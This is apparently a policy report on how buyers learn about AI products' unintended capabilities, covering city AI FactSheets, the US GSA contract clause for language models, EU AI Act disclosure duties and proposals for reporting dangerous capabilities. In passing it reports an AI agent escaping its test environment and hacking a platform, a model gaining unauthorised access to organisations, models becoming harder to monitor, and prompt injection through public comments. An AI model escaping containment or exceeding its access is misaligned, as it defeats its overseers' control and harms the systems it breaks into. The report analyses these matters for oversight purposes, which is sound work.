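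On performance, 21 of the 39 gave no results, though 18 of these mentioned a measure, such as accuracy. No seller got the top score. One of the better answers, for an office chatbot, reported that 79.5% of its responses were correct and relevant, against a target of 90%, but did not explain how the company had tested this. Others gave a percentage "based on internal testing". None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset that a buyer could find and try. The coalition's own example, for IBM's sound classifier, included the name of the public dataset and the scores.

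The scores involve some judgement, since the researchers decided which answers to count towards each topic. They measure how informative the answers are, not whether they are true. The sellers had all chosen to deal with a coalition that promotes disclosure, so they may well be more open than average. If so, a city that sent the form to a random group of sellers would probably get even less informative answers.

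### Why the answers are thin

The researchers also interviewed nine people from sellers and ten from public agencies. Many agency staff hoped to use the form to judge quality and risk, while sellers often saw it as a chance to promote their products. The registry may be the first place a customer sees a product, and one seller wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its FactSheet. Several sellers answered the question about performance with figures on time saved, such as a 70 to 90% reduction for writing a report.

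Some buyers encouraged this. A finance specialist in a small city said they didn't care how the AI was programmed, only how it solved the problem. Other agency staff wanted details about training data, but both sides acknowledged that many agencies lack the expertise to interpret them.

Public records laws also made sellers cautious, because they let outsiders request documents that a company has sent to a government agency. Small firms without much legal help found this especially worrying. "Everything's FOIAed," one seller said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act, and added that answers could end up with a competitor. Another considered its methods its competitive advantage and would not put them on the form. Sellers can be just as guarded about results. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a translation software company that told an agency its accuracy metric was proprietary,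 even though the agency had to compare its product with rival bids.

Integrators often could not describe a model they had not built, and several people suggested the form offer standard answers for common models. These would save time, and answers based on the developer's system card might be better than what an integrator would write from memory. However, they would leave out the integrator's own changes.

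### Whether this carries over to unintended capabilities

The study did not measure how well sellers disclose unintended capabilities. The form has no question about them, so an answer that omits them is not evidence that the seller was hiding anything. The researchers also defined AI broadly, with examples that include image-recognition tools as well as chatbots, and did not report separate scores for general-purpose systems.

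A completed FactSheet gives a city no reason to believe that a product lacks abilities outside its stated purpose. Adding a question to the form would not give integrators information that only the developer has.

Sellers would plausibly answer a question about unintended capabilities even less informatively than the one about performance, though this is unproven. More than half gave no results for the job they were selling their product to do, which they had a commercial reason to test. They have less reason to test for anything else. The high scores for use and context are only weak evidence that sellers will describe a product's boundaries, because saying that a tool is for permits is also the sales pitch, and it describes what customers should do with the tool, not what the tool can do.

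Sellers should also worry less about competitors here, since admitting that an assistant can list empty houses gives away no trade secret, and more about legal trouble, since the admission could be used against them after a burglary. They could even disclose attractive extras, such as translation or writing code, as marketing. A voluntary form might therefore produce a list of unintended capabilities that looks thorough but leaves out the ones a city most needs to know about.

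Someone could test this fairly cheaply by adding the question to the form for a year and having independent testers examine a sample of the products. Comparing the answers with the test results would show how much sellers had missed or left out.

### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet works better for starting a conversation than for judging a product. A vague answer can at least show an official what to ask next. One seller, asked about poor operating conditions, replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". A city could then describe its own use and ask what would happen there. Another seller wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, so an official could ask who the reviewers are and what they check.

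Sellers may also tell a buyer they trust things they would not put on a form. A privacy specialist at a city agency recalled a seller that answered imperfectly but openly because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha". One seller had found that sharing more led to better opportunities with state and local governments. These are individual impressions from people who volunteered for the coalition's work, but they fit sellers' incentives, because a company can explain a weakness in a meeting before a competitor or journalist reads about it.

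This defence is persuasive as long as somebody has the conversation. A small city may simply file the completed form, which can then give the impression that someone has examined the product. The researchers advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and advise cities to add independent audits, trials or tests of their own. They also suggest that agencies share their experiences as buyers. This may be the most useful suggestion for unintended capabilities, because a city whose residents have found a strange use for an assistant can warn others that run the same product. Under early plans for the registry, described in GovAI Coalition slides, agencies would report whether they had used a seller's AI.

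A conversation still needs a first question, and officials who follow the present form will mostly discuss the stated purpose.

### Three questions to add

A city could add the following to the FactSheet:

1. Which abilities outside the stated purpose has anyone tested this product for, with its tools and records connected? For each, state who tested it, which version they used, which safeguards were on, how many attempts they made and how these varied, and what happened. If nobody has tested for any, write "none tested".
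2. Which models does the product use, who developed them, and what has each developer published or told you about abilities outside the stated purpose? What have you changed since, including instructions, tools and further training?
3. Which records can the product read, what can it change or send, and which of these permissions does the stated purpose require?

The integrator can answer the third question without help because it built the connections, and the city can check the answer against its own systems. This question is the least ambitious of the three but may prevent the most harm. The city can have the integrator remove any unnecessary permission without knowing what the model might have done with it.

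For the second question, the integrator can name the models and pass on their system cards, but only the developer can disclose its unpublished findings. "The developer has told us nothing beyond its system card" would be an acceptable answer, and the city would then know to ask the developer.

Answering the first question takes both the integrator and the developer. The integrator can test the finished product, but the more demanding kinds of elicitation usually require the developer's help. A developer that sells directly to the city could answer for both, though it would still need the city's help to think of abuses involving permit records.

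Asking how much effort a seller put into testing makes a promotional answer easier to spot. Suppose one bidder writes that its platform undergoes extensive internal testing. Another writes that an engineer spent two days trying to get lists of empty houses, with the filters on and the records connected, and that 11 of 300 varied requests worked. The second answer is far more useful, and the city can check it by rerunning some of the requests. But it makes the second bidder look worse, so a city that prefers the bid with the fewest problems will discourage sellers from testing.

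The city could instead award points for how well bidders search for unintended capabilities, and let them fix what they find. It could treat "none tested" as an honest but incomplete answer, and require a test of two or three named capabilities before signing. This would give sellers a reason to look. A seller could still run a weak test, but it would have to describe the test to a buyer who might repeat it.

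The details should not go into a public registry, where burglars could learn which requests work. The registry could record what the seller tested and whether it fixed any problems, while the city's security staff could see the actual requests. Kuehnert and colleagues also recommend separating information by audience, and the coalition already restricts access to some FactSheets. Before promising confidentiality, the city should find out whether its state's public records law allows it to withhold the details.

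The answers will become outdated as the product changes. In the pledge for its registry, the GovAI Coalition asked sellers to maintain their FactSheets as well as complete them, but a city needs a binding contract term to enforce this.

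## The US federal contract clause for language models

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-25-22 on how federal agencies should buy AI. In autumn 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, added a binding contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for products that run on large language models. The clause requires sellers to report when a model becomes worse or less guarded, but not when it becomes able to do something new.

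### What M-25-22 requires of agencies

Vought's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from the end of September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It places most of its duties on the agency. While planning a purchase, the agency must identify "reasonably foreseeable use cases". When bids arrive, it must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable" to understand their capabilities and limitations. Before choosing a winner, it should look again for risks it missed earlier.

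Officials could discover an unintended capability at any of these points, but only if they look beyond the tool's intended use. A list of foreseeable uses will mostly contain things that staff are likely to do with the tool. The rules on test data also narrow the search. Agencies must run their independent evaluations on data they have defined themselves, which should be inaccessible to the vendor, so that it can't prepare for the test, and as close as possible to the data in daily use. Because the data is realistic, the score is a good guide to the tool's everyday work but a poor guide to its other capabilities.

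Contracts must also let the agency keep testing after the purchase, for example every quarter, and vendors must allow the access and time this takes. The memorandum is much weaker on new features. Agencies "should consider, where relevant," requiring vendors to give notice before adding AI features or components, so an agency could consider this, decide against it, and still comply.

M-25-22 does not cover the intelligence agencies, AI in a national security system, AI for basic research, or AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. It also excludes common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that corrects spelling. A word processor bought mainly for its AI functions would probably be covered, but one that is given a chat assistant in a routine update could be hard to classify.

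### Three versions of the clause

GSA released the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, on March 6, 2026. It applied to contracts for any kind of AI and gave the government a licence to use the system for any lawful purpose. Under the draft, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's discretionary policies. That wording might have required a summarising tool that could write exploits to write them for any official with a lawful reason to ask, even if the developer normally blocked such requests.

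GSA published a revised draft of the clause on June 17 in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments until August 3. The draft covered contracts in which a language model would process government data. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), GSA changed the clause's title from safeguarding AI systems to safeguarding data but kept most of the government's control over the system.

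GSA issued the final version at the end of September as a class deviation, a departure from its usual regulations that it can adopt before completing formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on October 19. Contracting officers could use it earlier and, at their discretion, add it to existing contracts, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products if the language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. The clause therefore covers some office software that M-25-22 may leave out.

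| Term | March draft | Version in effect from October 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Government testing | The government may run its own benchmarks at any time, and the seller must provide the tools | The government may run its own benchmarks, and the seller must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Notice of changes | Within seven days of identifying any change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards, performance or truthfulness | The same deadline, but only for a "material change" |
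| Access to a successor model | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | The same, with a looser rule if another company retires the model |
| Suspension by the government | Until the seller has dealt with performance issues | At any time |

### Why a new ability triggers no notice

The final text, as Will quotes it, requires the seller to report a "material change that materially increases" biased output. The seller must also report changes that reduce safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or that degrade the performance or truthfulness of the output. All of these are changes for the worse. A model that starts to write better summaries and can now also write exploits has not become more biased, less guarded or less accurate, so the seller has nothing to report.

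An agency's lawyer could argue that a model with a dangerous new ability is less well guarded, because safeguards that were adequate for its predecessor are no longer enough. This argument is reasonable as a matter of safety, but the clause's wording gives it weak support. The seller could reply that the clause concerns changes that decrease the guardrails, and that the guardrails have not changed.

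The notice may also come after the change has reached users, because the seven days run from when the seller identifies the change, as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. A seller that never compares the safeguards of two versions may identify nothing and owe no notice. The clause thus creates the same incentive not to look that Polinsky and Shavell found in their model.

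Some other terms partly close the gap. When the seller gives an agency access to a successor model, it must make reasonable efforts to supply the documentation, which should include any system card the developer has published with results on hacking. The March draft went further and let the government request system cards, known limitations and any other information it needed to evaluate the system's risks. But this covered only existing documents, and the June draft exempted trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports. A developer could plausibly classify unpublished test results as trade secrets.

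The March draft would also have required 30 days' notice before a planned material change to the list of AI systems in use. An agency would have learned a new model's name from this notice, but not its capabilities.

Under the final clause, sellers of agents must provide a summary of the steps the system took, the models it used and the sources it consulted, as far as the system records them. An official who reads this summary could notice that a summarising tool had begun to run code. But the summary covers only what the system did, so it would not reveal an ability that nobody has used. Sellers must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, but gaining an ability does not violate it.

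The agency's right to test is the most useful of these terms. According to Will, the government may assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", which is broad enough to include hacking or any other ability an official chooses to test. The clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a seller could not rely on a usage policy that forbids such tests. These terms help an agency that already knows what to ask, but as Will, Zava and Wiley describe the final clause, no term requires the seller to volunteer that a model has gained an ability.

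### A summarising tool with a new model

Suppose an agency uses a tool to summarise public comments on proposed regulations. An integrator built the tool on a model hosted by the model's developer. The developer announces that it will retire the model in 61 days, the same notice that, according to Zava, Anthropic gave in September 2026 for a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The recommended successor is a little better at summarising and far better at finding software flaws, a difference similar to that between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

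The developer controls the retirement date, so the looser rule applies. The integrator has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and must then make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it becomes available. If the integrator takes the full five business days, the agency has about 54 days to try the new model. If the developer had given only two weeks' notice, the agency would have had about one week, and the integrator would still have complied.

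| What happens | What the integrator owes the agency | What the agency learns about the hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer announces the retirement | Notice within five business days | Nothing, unless the developer's notice mentions it |
| The successor becomes available | Best efforts to provide access | As much as the agency's own tests and reading turn up |
| The successor summarises better | Nothing | Nothing |
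| The successor finds software flaws far better | Nothing | Nothing |
| The successor refuses fewer hacking requests than the old model | Notice within seven days of identifying this, if it is material | Probably something, because the notice must describe the negative impacts found |

The agency might test the successor on 200 old batches of comments for which its staff have written good summaries, checking whether the tool misses arguments, invents some, or treats one side less fairly. The successor does better than the old model on all three, so the agency approves the change. These tests are sensible for a summarising tool, but none of them involves software.

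An official could also give both versions a short program with a known flaw and ask what is wrong with it. If only the new version finds the flaw, the agency has found an important difference in a few minutes. The agency would learn much less from a refusal, because the clause gives the government a right to test the system as deployed and configured for its users, which means with the safeguards on. The new version's system card would probably be more informative, but someone at the agency would have to read its section on hacking before approving the tool, even if the tool is only meant for summaries.

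The ability matters most if the tool can open attachments and run programs on the agency's network, because a stranger could hide instructions in a comment to try to turn the tool against that network. The agency would then want to remove some of the tool's permissions before the switch to the new model. Its security staff might also want to use the ability on the agency's own software. In both cases, notice is useful only if the agency receives it before the new model arrives.

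If the agency finds out later, it can at least act quickly, because under the final text, as quoted by Will, the government "retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time". The March and June drafts allowed suspension only for performance issues, which would have been awkward to claim when the tool's performance had just improved. But the agency would probably have to pay to replace the tool. In the March draft, a contractor owed decommissioning costs only if the agency terminated the contract for a breach of the terms on truthfulness and neutrality, and the integrator in this example has not breached those terms.

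### What the industry objected to

Sellers' main objections to the drafts were the cost and being held responsible for other companies. The March draft made the contractor answerable for compliance with the clause by every provider of the AI system, including providers that had signed nothing. The June draft divided the supply chain into four roles, each with its own terms for the contractor to pass on (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these terms would still reach developers with no part in the main contract.

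An integrator has little power to impose federal terms on a large AI company, and may have no contact with the developer of a model it downloaded. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the June draft's narrower government licence but called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. It also asked for a phased timetable and a lighter compliance burden. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft departed from commercial practice and left unclear when a model counts as processing data. ACT argued in its *Public Comments of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) that the wording on material changes was too absolute, and wanted sellers to have time to fix problems.

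Larger companies, including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia, also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the draft's "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

GSA largely accepted that argument. Under the final clause, a contractor passes the duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must make best efforts to vet them. GSA mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and instead required reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. It also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026) reports that some of the earlier commenters were relieved in October but still worried about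 how the clause would work in practice.

Applying the clause's duties to firms that handle government data makes sense for data protection, since a developer that never receives an agency's files cannot leak them. It works badly for disclosing unintended capabilities, because what a developer knows about its model doesn't depend on who handles the files. If the developer of the summarising tool's model hosts it, government data passes through the developer's servers, so the duties should apply to it. If the integrator downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, the developer handles no government data and has no duties under the clause. The same may be true of a developer whose model runs on another company's cloud service. The integrator is then the only firm with a duty to report, and it has to rely on what the developer publishes.

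The sellers' complaint about cost would be stronger against a duty to report every new ability, so a short list like the one in the federal biology policy would be more practical. An agency could name a few abilities, such as finding software flaws or identifying people from partial records, and require notice before any change of model if the integrator knows, or the developer has reported, that the new model is materially better at one of them. It could also require the integrator to include the new model's system card and state which of the named abilities nobody has tested.

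Agencies could try this without waiting for GSA's formal rulemaking. M-25-22 already suggests they consider asking for notice of new features, and GSA's March draft let the parties to an order agree to supplement the terms on model changes. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause, but warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power.

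## What the EU AI Act makes developers tell their customers

The GSA clause applies to a developer only through a chain of contracts, but the EU AI Act puts duties directly on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. The regulator can get a full account of a model's tests, firms that build on the model get a shorter description, and the developer has to tell ordinary buyers almost nothing.

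### Purpose for systems, capability for models

The Act treats most AI as an ordinary product with an intended purpose. *Article 3* defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A provider is a firm that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. If a European city bought the permit assistant, the integrator would be the provider of the system, the AI company would be the provider of the model, and the city would be a "deployer".

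Some purposes, such as screening job applicants, make a system high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of its intended purpose and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A resident asking the permit assistant for a neighbour's file would be an example of such misuse. But the integrator would not have these duties, because answering permit questions is not a high-risk purpose.

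MLex's *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* observes that the concept of intended purpose is typical of product safety law but "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. The seller writes the statement of purpose and can keep it narrow. The same model could power a permit assistant and a recruitment tool, but the Act would class only the recruitment tool as high-risk. The Act also defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider can measure performance as the Act defines it without examining anything else the system can do.

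Foreseeable misuse widens the search a little, but a provider cannot foresee the misuse of an ability it does not know about. The term is also unclear. White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) criticizes the definition for relying on an intended purpose without explaining whether the provider, the deployer or someone else determines it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, adds that the purpose of general-purpose systems and agents can be harder to discern.

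*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, notes that the first draft did not cover general-purpose models. The final Act has separate rules for them. A model is classed as having "systemic risk", and faces stricter rules, if its abilities match those of the most advanced models. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the amended text, says a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

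### What each party receives

The regulator for these models is the AI Office, a part of the Commission.

| Who receives it | What they receive about the model or system | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office, for any general-purpose model | Technical documentation, including the testing process and evaluation results | On request |
| AI Office, for a model with systemic risk | Reports of serious incidents as well and, from developers that sign the Code of Practice, a report on the model's risks | Incidents without undue delay; the risk report before the model goes on the market |
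| Integrator | Information on the model's capabilities and limitations | Without having to ask |
| The public | A summary of the training content | When the developer publishes it |
| Buyer of a high-risk system | Instructions for use, including known risks from foreseeable misuse | With the system, once these rules apply |
| Buyer of any other system | Nothing about abilities outside the stated purpose | Never |

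Article 53(1)(b) entitles integrators to information about the model, and Annex XII lists the minimum contents. The developer must describe the tasks it intends the model to perform, its usage policy, how the model can interact with other software, its size and design, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the data used for training and testing. The list does not include test results. A developer whose model can write exploits could complete every item without disclosing that ability, mentioning only that the model is intended for programming.

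Article 53 also requires, more broadly, that the information give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. An integrator could argue that a good understanding of Claude Mythos 5 includes knowing how well it hacks. The developer could reply that its test results are trade secrets, which the same paragraph protects. The integrator has the better argument where the developer could describe an ability in general terms without revealing its testing methods.

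An integrator that thinks a developer has withheld too much can complain to the Commission, which opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* on July 31, 2026. A city cannot use this channel unless it builds systems itself, and the Commission's general *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The integrator must design the permit assistant so that the residents who use it know they are talking to a machine.

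Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and technical details public, do not have to give documentation to the AI Office or integrators. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. An integrator that builds on a small open model may therefore get only what the developer chose to publish.

### When the buyer becomes a provider

If the city's personnel office began using the permit assistant to rank job applicants, the city could become responsible for it as a provider. Under *Article 25*, anyone who makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's duties, even if the system is general-purpose. The MLex article, in the version carried by CEE Legal Matters, gives the example of a company whose staff use Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs after Microsoft has forbidden this. Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry,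 calls the provisions a potential "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

Amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026 specify what the original provider must give the new one: technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and targeted access for testing. A buyer that becomes the new provider therefore has a much stronger claim to information than one that uses the product as sold.

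But the original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The integrator can put such a clause in its standard terms. Even without the exception, an unintended ability that works well is not obviously a limitation or a failure, so a provider could in good faith leave it out of its disclosures.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This gives the maker of a high-risk system, such as a recruitment tool, more leverage over a model's developer than the maker of a permit assistant has.

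A firm that changes the model itself can become the provider of a model. The test comes from Commission guidance of July 2025, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the threshold as one-third of the computation used to train the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so an integrator that trains the permit assistant to sound friendlier would not have to document the new version as a model, even if the training had changed what the assistant can do.

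### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act gives little detail on how developers should test models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires evaluations that reflect "the state of the art", including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply, although the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

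For every general-purpose model, signatories fill in the *Model Documentation Form*. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators, so regulators and customers receive different information. Integrators should get their items without asking, while authorities have to request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose.

The Code's safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Signatories always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also list other risks that the model could pose on a large scale, using what they know about it and similar models, incidents and near misses, and any warnings from the AI Office. They then analyse the list to decide which risks are systemic. A developer that read about a rival's model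 gaining an unexpected ability would therefore have a reason to look for the same ability in its own model.

Few other rules come this close to a duty to search for abilities nobody has listed. METR's (2025) outline of a developer's safety framework, which draws partly on the Code, includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours. But the search is for risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so it would not cover an ability that could embarrass one city or help a few burglars.

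Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that the Code also requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that reduce the chance of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. Their effort must match the abilities of likely misusers and the way people will use the model. This standard is better than a fixed test because it rises as attackers get more skilled, but it is hard to enforce. To judge whether a developer met it, an outsider needs to know the token budgets, tools and number of attempts.

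Before putting a model on the market, signatories send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as covering how they identified, analysed and reduced the systemic risks. The Office also gets unredacted access to each signatory's general safety framework within five business days of its confirmation. The framework must include estimates of when the developer will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has now, so the regulator may receive a forecast, never shown to customers, of a jump in hacking ability. Under the Code, signatories are asked to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

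Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, while Meta refused and claimed that it restricted innovation. The Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, though the Commission warns that some names may take time to appear. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, is not on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act and show the Commission how they do so.

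### Enforcement since August 2026

The model rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the Commission still prefers to begin with informal discussions. It has few staff for formal enforcement. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

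The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions on Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models in use (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A developer that ignores a request gets another and then risks a fine.

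An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded information. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

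Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Article 3 excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model, and the Code extends this assessment to the period before release. If the exclusion prevails, the AI Office will have no power over a model before release, when its developer is most likely to discover a surprising ability.

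The July amendments also postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started in August 2026. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, with some systems for public authorities exempt until 2030. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the model rules. A city buying in 2026 may therefore find that neither the duties owed to its integrator nor those owed to the city itself apply yet.

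Published documentation is uneven. Euractiv reports that many developers had provided only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none, although the Act makes these compulsory. The Future of Life Institute compared the publications of eight developers, four of which have signed the Code's safety chapter, with the Code's elicitation standard. Such a comparison can show which methods a developer reports, such as flexible token limits in hacking tests, but not how well it used them. No public study seems to have assessed the documents that integrators receive. Such a study would be difficult because signatories do not have to publish these documents, as the Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* points out.

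### One ability's path from the test to the buyer

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code finds that its new model can break into a common type of web database. The discovery does not start a reporting deadline, because the Act reserves the term "serious incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. But cyberattacks are on the Code's fixed list of risks, so the developer must analyse the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and describe it in the model report.

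The AI Office receives the report before the model goes on sale in June. It can ask for access and run its own tests. It must keep the developer's trade secrets confidential, and if it agrees that the safeguards are adequate, it has no reason to contact the model's future users.

At release, the integrator gets the information in Annex XII. A developer doing the minimum lists programming among the intended tasks and attaches a usage policy that forbids hacking. The integrator can infer very little from the ban about whether the model can hack, since developers also forbid things their models do badly. The test result doesn't reach the integrator unless the developer interprets "good understanding" broadly or publishes the result in a system card.

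The city gets the permit assistant and its instructions. Even if the integrator has read about the database attacks, the Act does not require it to tell the city about them when the system is not high-risk. The city may keep its permits in the type of database these attacks target, and if it had been told, it could have restricted the assistant's access in an afternoon.

Burglaries in one city are not a systemic risk, so the Act does not require the developer to look for the model's ability to list empty houses, or to report it even to the AI Office. If the integrator found this ability during its own tests, the city would have to rely on its contract to be told about it.

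### Whether the details should stay confidential

Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and confidential business information (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, also lists public and national security as reasons for confidentiality (Springlex).

Both reasons have some merit. A report explaining how testers got a model to attack databases would help attackers do the same, and one describing a developer's testing methods would help its rivals. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid. After the June export order on Anthropic's models, a developer might privately tell a regulator things it would leave out of a public report.

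However, secrecy leaves the buyer uninformed, while attackers can experiment with the model as soon as it is on sale. The AI Office knows about the model but not about each city's records and permissions, so it cannot reduce the risk on the city's behalf. Outsiders also cannot check a confidential report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

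A regulator could decide case by case what customers need to know. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses Article 53 alongside *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a case about a woman whom a phone company refused a contract because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The AI Office could play a similar role for model reports, though 36 evaluators could not do this for every purchase.

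Developers can avoid much of the conflict by disclosing the ability but not the method, as Anthropic did when it announced Mythos Preview. The statement "This model is far better than the last at breaking into web databases" would be enough for a city to review the assistant's permissions, and it would give an attacker no instructions. The Commission could make this normal practice by adding a line on materially new abilities to Annex XII, which Article 53 allows it to amend as technology develops. Integrators would then receive the warning, but the city would still need a contract term requiring its integrator to pass it on.

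## Reporting new capabilities to government before release

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice send a regulator a report on a model's risks before the model goes on the market. In the United States, the federal government relies mainly on developers' cooperation. Researchers proposed a formal reporting system in 2024, but the White House has since set up a looser one and kept its rules secret.

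### A clearing house for dangerous abilities

In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with 66 experts to design a system for reporting dangerous AI capabilities. People who discover such a capability ("finders") would report it to a government office (the "coordinator"), which would pass the important reports to people who can prepare for it ("defenders"). The system would cover high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts obtain biological weapons, automating attacks on many kinds of computer system, and evading human control by deception.

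A developer's own staff, testers it hires, government evaluators or independent researchers could find a new capability. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report it, while reporting would be voluntary for everyone else. A shorter memo, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), suggests applying the duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

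A report would identify the model and list every test for dual-use capabilities, with the results, the scale of the testing and who took part. Knowing the scale would help a coordinator distinguish a thorough search that found nothing from a brief one. The report would also describe the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing model.

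The coordinator would sort reports by the response they need. O'Brien and colleagues propose adapting the categories that US officials use for software flaws, which include "track", "attend" and "act". They prefer these to a severity score, which does not always help officials decide what to do. Finders with a good record could get an electronic signature that moves their reports up the queue.

Each kind of risk would have a lead agency, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for hacking and the health department for biological weapons. The lead agency would bring in other agencies and companies, such as suppliers of synthetic DNA. No existing agency is responsible for models that act without human control, so the coordinator would handle those itself. A threat to hundreds of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

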